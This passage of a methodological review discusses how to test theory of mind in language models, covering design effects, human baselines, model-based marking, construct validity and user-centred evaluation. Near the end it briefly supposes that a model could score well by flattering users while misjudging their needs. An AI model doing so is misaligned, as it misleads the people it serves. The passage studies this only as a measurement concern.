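Using many versions of the same story causes a similar problem, because they provide less information than the same number of independent stories. The statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) describes in connection with testing language models, measures this loss. It equals 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of versions of each story and *ρ* is the correlation between their scores. Trott's 192 passages consist of 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. If the correlation is 0.5, the design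 effect is 1 + 0.5 × 15 = 8.5, and the 192 passages provide as much information as about 23 independent ones. The margin of error on the best open model's score of 74.5% then grows from about 6 points either way to about 18.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and counterbalancing can make the actual value much lower. For example, a model that always named the original location would score 50% on any twelve counterbalanced scenarios. Researchers therefore have to estimate the correlation from each model's answers. Miller did this for two reading tests with several questions per passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by 10% on the other.

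Shared stories also reduce the effective size of large suites. BigToM's 5,000 items come from 200 templates with 25 conditions each, so with a correlation of 0.5 within templates they would be worth about 385 independent items, still far more than most adapted tests have. The usual correction for shared stories needs about 50 stories, by one rule of thumb that *GYROval* cites, and Trott's test has only twelve. Bowyer and colleagues found that the corrected intervals were too narrow on small tests, and they suggest Bayesian methods that model differences in difficulty between groups of questions.

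None of these intervals account for faulty items. ToMi's code stored the wrong answer for about one in seven of its development questions, so a model that answered every question correctly would lose about 14 points. Generating more stories with the same program would not reveal the cause.

### Human baselines and marking

In the review by Sarıtaş and colleagues, 49 papers tested language models. Of these, 39 reported automatic scores and 10 had experts judge the answers. Only 17 of the 49 compared the models with people on the same task.

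Human baselines for written tests can be inexpensive. ToMBench's cost about 300 dollars. Adapted tests already have human scores, but many of those came from children who watched dolls or answered aloud, often under more lenient scoring rules, as with the six-year-olds in Kosinski's comparison. Scores from a few dozen adults who read the same text as the model can be a better baseline than scores from thousands of children who took the original test.

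Marking is harder to do cheaply. *ToMChallenges*, one of the early suites, asks six kinds of question about each order of belief, from multiple choice to fully open, and uses GPT-4 to mark the answers. Chen, Jiang and colleagues warn in their survey that a model's marking may be only as good as its own theory of mind. For example, a model that can't explain why someone told a white lie can hardly judge another model's explanation. Sarıtaş and colleagues note that models may also give higher marks to longer answers or to their own. Human markers avoid some of these problems, but they are slow and have their own biases.

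Open questions are useful in both approaches because a model can decline to answer them. GPT-4 did this in the story about Jill's curtains, and some models tested in *ToMChallenges* replied that the story did not specify where a character called Juanita would look for a towel.

### Giving people's answers or reasoning as people do

Hu and colleagues describe two things researchers may mean when they ask whether a model "has" theory of mind. People see an action *A* and infer a mental state *M* by some mental process *f*. A model reads about the same action and gives an answer *M*′ by its own process *f*′. Researchers may be asking whether the model gives the same answers as people (*M*′ = *M*) or whether it works them out in the same way (*f*′ = *f*). A still stronger claim is that the shared process uses a theory, meaning a general model of how mental states cause actions, which can be run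 backwards to explain what someone did.

A model can give correct answers without using the reasoning a test is meant to detect, as in Ullman's example of a machine that has memorised its multiplication answers. Hu and colleagues would like more tests to examine how models reach their answers. Since any test has to measure behaviour, evidence about the process must come from how answers change across carefully chosen items. One of their examples is AGENT, a benchmark of animated scenes. A program might learn from scenes in which a figure crosses a bridge instead of going around a pit, and then be tested on scenes in which the figure can go through a hole in a barrier instead of around it. Both kinds of scene follow the principle that people avoid needless effort. Hu and colleagues also recommend BigToM for its causal template.

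Both approaches can use this method. The Leiden group's completely new stories and Strachan's faux pas stories with three endings are small-scale examples. Suites can include many more such contrasts, but averaging all the results together discards most of the information in them. Even a model that handles every contrast might be using a process that nobody thought to test for.

Researchers can look for *f*′ more directly in a model's internal activity, and the best current evidence suggests that it differs from *f*. Sahin and colleagues contrast their results with brain imaging, which links reasoning about beliefs to the right temporoparietal junction. This brain area responds much more to false beliefs than to photographs, maps or signs with the same content. One study also found that its activity reflects what a person believes but not whether the belief is true. The attention heads in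 Qwen2.5-14B show almost the reverse pattern, because they respond mainly to whether a representation is out of date, regardless of its kind.

This comparison is rough, because brain studies differ on how specialised the area is and the model may contain other machinery specific to beliefs. Still, it is a reason not to infer a human process from human-like answers.

### Passes that mean less than they seem to

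Hu and colleagues use the term "training away" for updating a model on the items it failed without changing how it solves such problems in general. In the multiplication example, this would mean adding each missed problem to the memorised answers. They are mainly concerned about closed models, which developers can keep updating, possibly with the prompts that researchers send them. Whereas ordinary contamination can make a new model look better than an old one, training away can make a single model seem to improve while it is in use. Writing new items is only a temporary solution, because developers may train the model on them once someone has sent them to it.

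Their remedy is to test models that do not change, ideally ones with public weights. This was not yet standard practice. Of the 49 papers that Sarıtaş and colleagues counted, 42 had tested GPT models and 25 had tested open ones.

Developers could tune a model to either kind of test, by correcting its answers to a dozen adapted items by hand or by training it on a whole benchmark suite. When Sclar's group trained a small model on ExploreToM's stories, its score improved greatly on ToMi but not on FANToM, which may illustrate the effect of training on a suite.

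It is less clear that developers have trained away failures on theory-of-mind tests. More than two years after Ullman published his altered stories, GPT-5 and the other models in de Haan's thesis still did badly on new ones about transparent containers and objects lying on top of something, so any attempt to remove these failures had not worked. FANToM gives another reason to prefer fixed models, because GPT-4's score on it fell by almost half within months, although the version was supposedly the same.

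A model can also pass an entirely new item for the wrong reason. In an example from Hu and colleagues, Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may answer that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually there. The wording contains no clue to the answer, so checking the text for shortcuts would not reveal the problem.

Hand-written stories are more prone to bias than randomly combined ones because writers naturally put things in sensible places, and a small test with only one version of each story cannot detect this bias. The best protection is to swap the two locations in each story, as Kosinski and Trott's group did. ToMi's random combinations, such as a banana in a suitcase, also help.

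### Failures that mean less than they seem to

As models improve, researchers write harder items to find the models' limits. Hu and colleagues point out that these items usually also make heavier auxiliary demands, such as keeping track of more characters, reading a longer text or reasoning about physical objects. A model may fail because of one of these demands even if it could have worked out the character's belief. Psychologists have had the same problem when testing children, and simpler versions of their tasks have revealed some understanding of minds at younger ages.

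Benchmark suites often make extra demands on memory or on keeping track of information, as FANToM does with its long conversations. In adapted tests, the extra demands may instead fall on the human participants, such as the Leiden children who had to type their explanations. Any comparison between models and people therefore has to consider the demands on both.

Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers state a test's auxiliary demands and include a control for each. Adapted tests often have an advantage here because many psychological tests already include questions about memory and the real state of the world. Suites can go further by varying one demand at a time, for example by lengthening a story without changing what any character knows. But some demands, such as the bookkeeping in FANToM, are hard to separate from theory of mind.

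Why a model fails also matters less for some purposes. If a mistake could harm a user, it is reasonable to require the model to answer correctly however complicated the situation is.

Turning an acted scene into text can itself cause failures. A child watching two dolls decides what to pay attention to, whereas a writer chooses every detail in a story. Hu and colleagues imagine adding a detail to the transparent popcorn bag story, that Sam cannot smell or taste what is inside. This would be too obvious to notice in an acted scene, but stating it in writing may lead readers to think that Sam can rely only on the label.

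One of Shapira's altered stories contains a misleading hint. A hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly", its label says that it holds video. An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The correct answer is that she expects audio, but the word "confusingly" suggests that someone will be confused. One suspected cause of errors is that training models to be helpful makes them read too much into such hints.

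In Trott's passages, the verb "thinks" changed the answers of both people and models, which supports the general point that wording can affect results. Benchmark suites that borrow their plots from the Sally-Anne task have the same problem. FANToM avoids it by using conversations, which have no narrator whose wording could hint at the answer, but it worsens the problem of length because these conversations are much longer than a Sally-Anne story.

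### Whether a human test keeps its meaning

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several ways to assess it, such as checking whether the items cover every important aspect of the ability and whether scores correlate with those on tests of similar abilities but not with those on tests of different ones. A test that meets these standards with children may not meet them with language models.

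*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) takes the strongest position against using human psychological tests on models. It argues that these tests are calibrated to a particular population, and that inferring human traits from a model's scores without new evidence is a basic error. Muchovej and colleagues argue more specifically that developmental tests control for cues that might help a child, but a test for a model also needs items unlike anything in its training data.

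One study tested GPT-4o on two sets of items with the same logical structure. In ContainerWorld, Jason can open a nearby box or walk about fifty steps to a basket, and GPT-4o is told what he likes and what fruit he thinks each contains. In MovieWorld, he chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, with genres in place of fruit. If GPT-4o applied the same general understanding of people to both, its answers should largely correspond. The correlation between the two sets was 0.78 for inferred beliefs, but only 0.48 for predicted actions and 0.18 for inferred desires. Some disagreement is reasonable, since a long wait may put people off more than a short walk, but a correlation of 0.18 indicates almost no relationship.

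The human tests are also less well established than people in this debate tend to assume. Wang and colleagues report that only 20.2% of the children's tests in the ATOMS inventory came with any information about reliability or validity. They also cite a 2017 study which found that the items within the Strange Stories, and within second-order false-belief tests, correlated poorly with one another. A researcher who gives the Strange Stories to a model may therefore be relying on evidence that was already weak for people.

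Human tests can still be useful for models, because their items are often well designed and results from people show which items are ambiguous. But a score does not automatically mean the same thing for a model as for a person, so researchers have to show that it predicts something else about the model. The results so far are discouraging, since the same models did not do best across Shapira's six tests, or across Slater's questions and goals.

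Benchmark suites are better for this kind of check, which needs many models, because researchers can run many models through them cheaply. *GYROval* reports that with a panel of 11 to 20 models, a statistical test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gives one 8% to 12% of the time. The Leiden study, with eleven models, falls within that range of panel sizes. Models from the same family also resemble one another, so even Trott's 41 models are not 41 independent cases.

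### Tests designed around users

Construct validity may seem irrelevant to people who build or use chatbots. Wang and colleagues suggest that, in practice, how a model behaves towards users may matter more than whether it has theory of mind. Riemer's group likewise defined functional theory of mind by what a system achieves.

Judging a model only by its answers is reasonable as long as the test resembles the use. A memorised multiplication table is good enough for a shop that sells only a few items at fixed prices. But chatbot users constantly raise situations that no one has tested. Developers therefore have a practical reason to care how a model reaches its answers, because that affects whether it will cope with those situations.

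Wang and colleagues propose that researchers first interview users, or design systems with them, to find out which kinds of understanding are welcome in a particular application, and then turn the findings into measures. They expect the answers to vary. An assistant that guesses someone's thoughts too accurately may feel intrusive, and a driver using a navigation system mostly wants directions. A conventional test gives full marks for every correct guess about a mental state, whether or not anyone would want the model to act on it.

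They would also replace single questions with conversations in which the model can detect and correct its own misunderstandings. One possible measure is the number of turns it takes to understand the user. People often work this way, but benchmark suites and adapted tests usually don't score it.

The proposal's proponents acknowledge that it would be hard to turn such varied preferences into a benchmark that other researchers can easily use. A model might also score well by flattering its users while misjudging what they needed.

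Sampling error is also a serious problem again. In the user study by Gong and colleagues, people ranked replies from GPT-4o and three modified versions. A version prompted to foresee what might happen and reflect on it came first 29% of the time, compared with 22% for the original. But agreement between participants was 0.015 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The participants may have been unable to notice the differences, or may have wanted different things, and it is hard to determine which with about 50 people per model family.

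### Choosing an approach

A benchmark suite is better for tracking progress across many models, provided that the models stay fixed and researchers report each type of question separately. It is also better for finding unexpected weaknesses. An adapted psychological test is better for comparing a model with children or patients, as long as the model and the people receive the same text and answer in the same format. It also suits questions about explanations, because people can read every answer.

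Researchers usually need a few precise contrasts to find out why a model gives a particular answer. Strachan's six faux pas stories with three endings revealed more about GPT-4's caution than ToMBench's 560 multiple-choice questions about faux pas could have. Studying a model's internal activity requires equally precise contrasts, but many more of them. Sahin and colleagues used 129 to 198 matched prompt pairs per comparison, all from a few templates. Neither approach can show whether users will benefit, because that requires conversations with users.

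Researchers can also combine the approaches by using a small test to find a revealing contrast and then writing many separate stories around it. If versions of the same story have a correlation of 0.5, a 192-item test made of 96 stories in two versions each provides as much information as 128 independent items. A test of the same size made of twelve stories in sixteen versions each provides only as much as 23. With 96 stories, the researchers would have to write 84 more stories and balance features such as the order of locations across stories instead of within each one.
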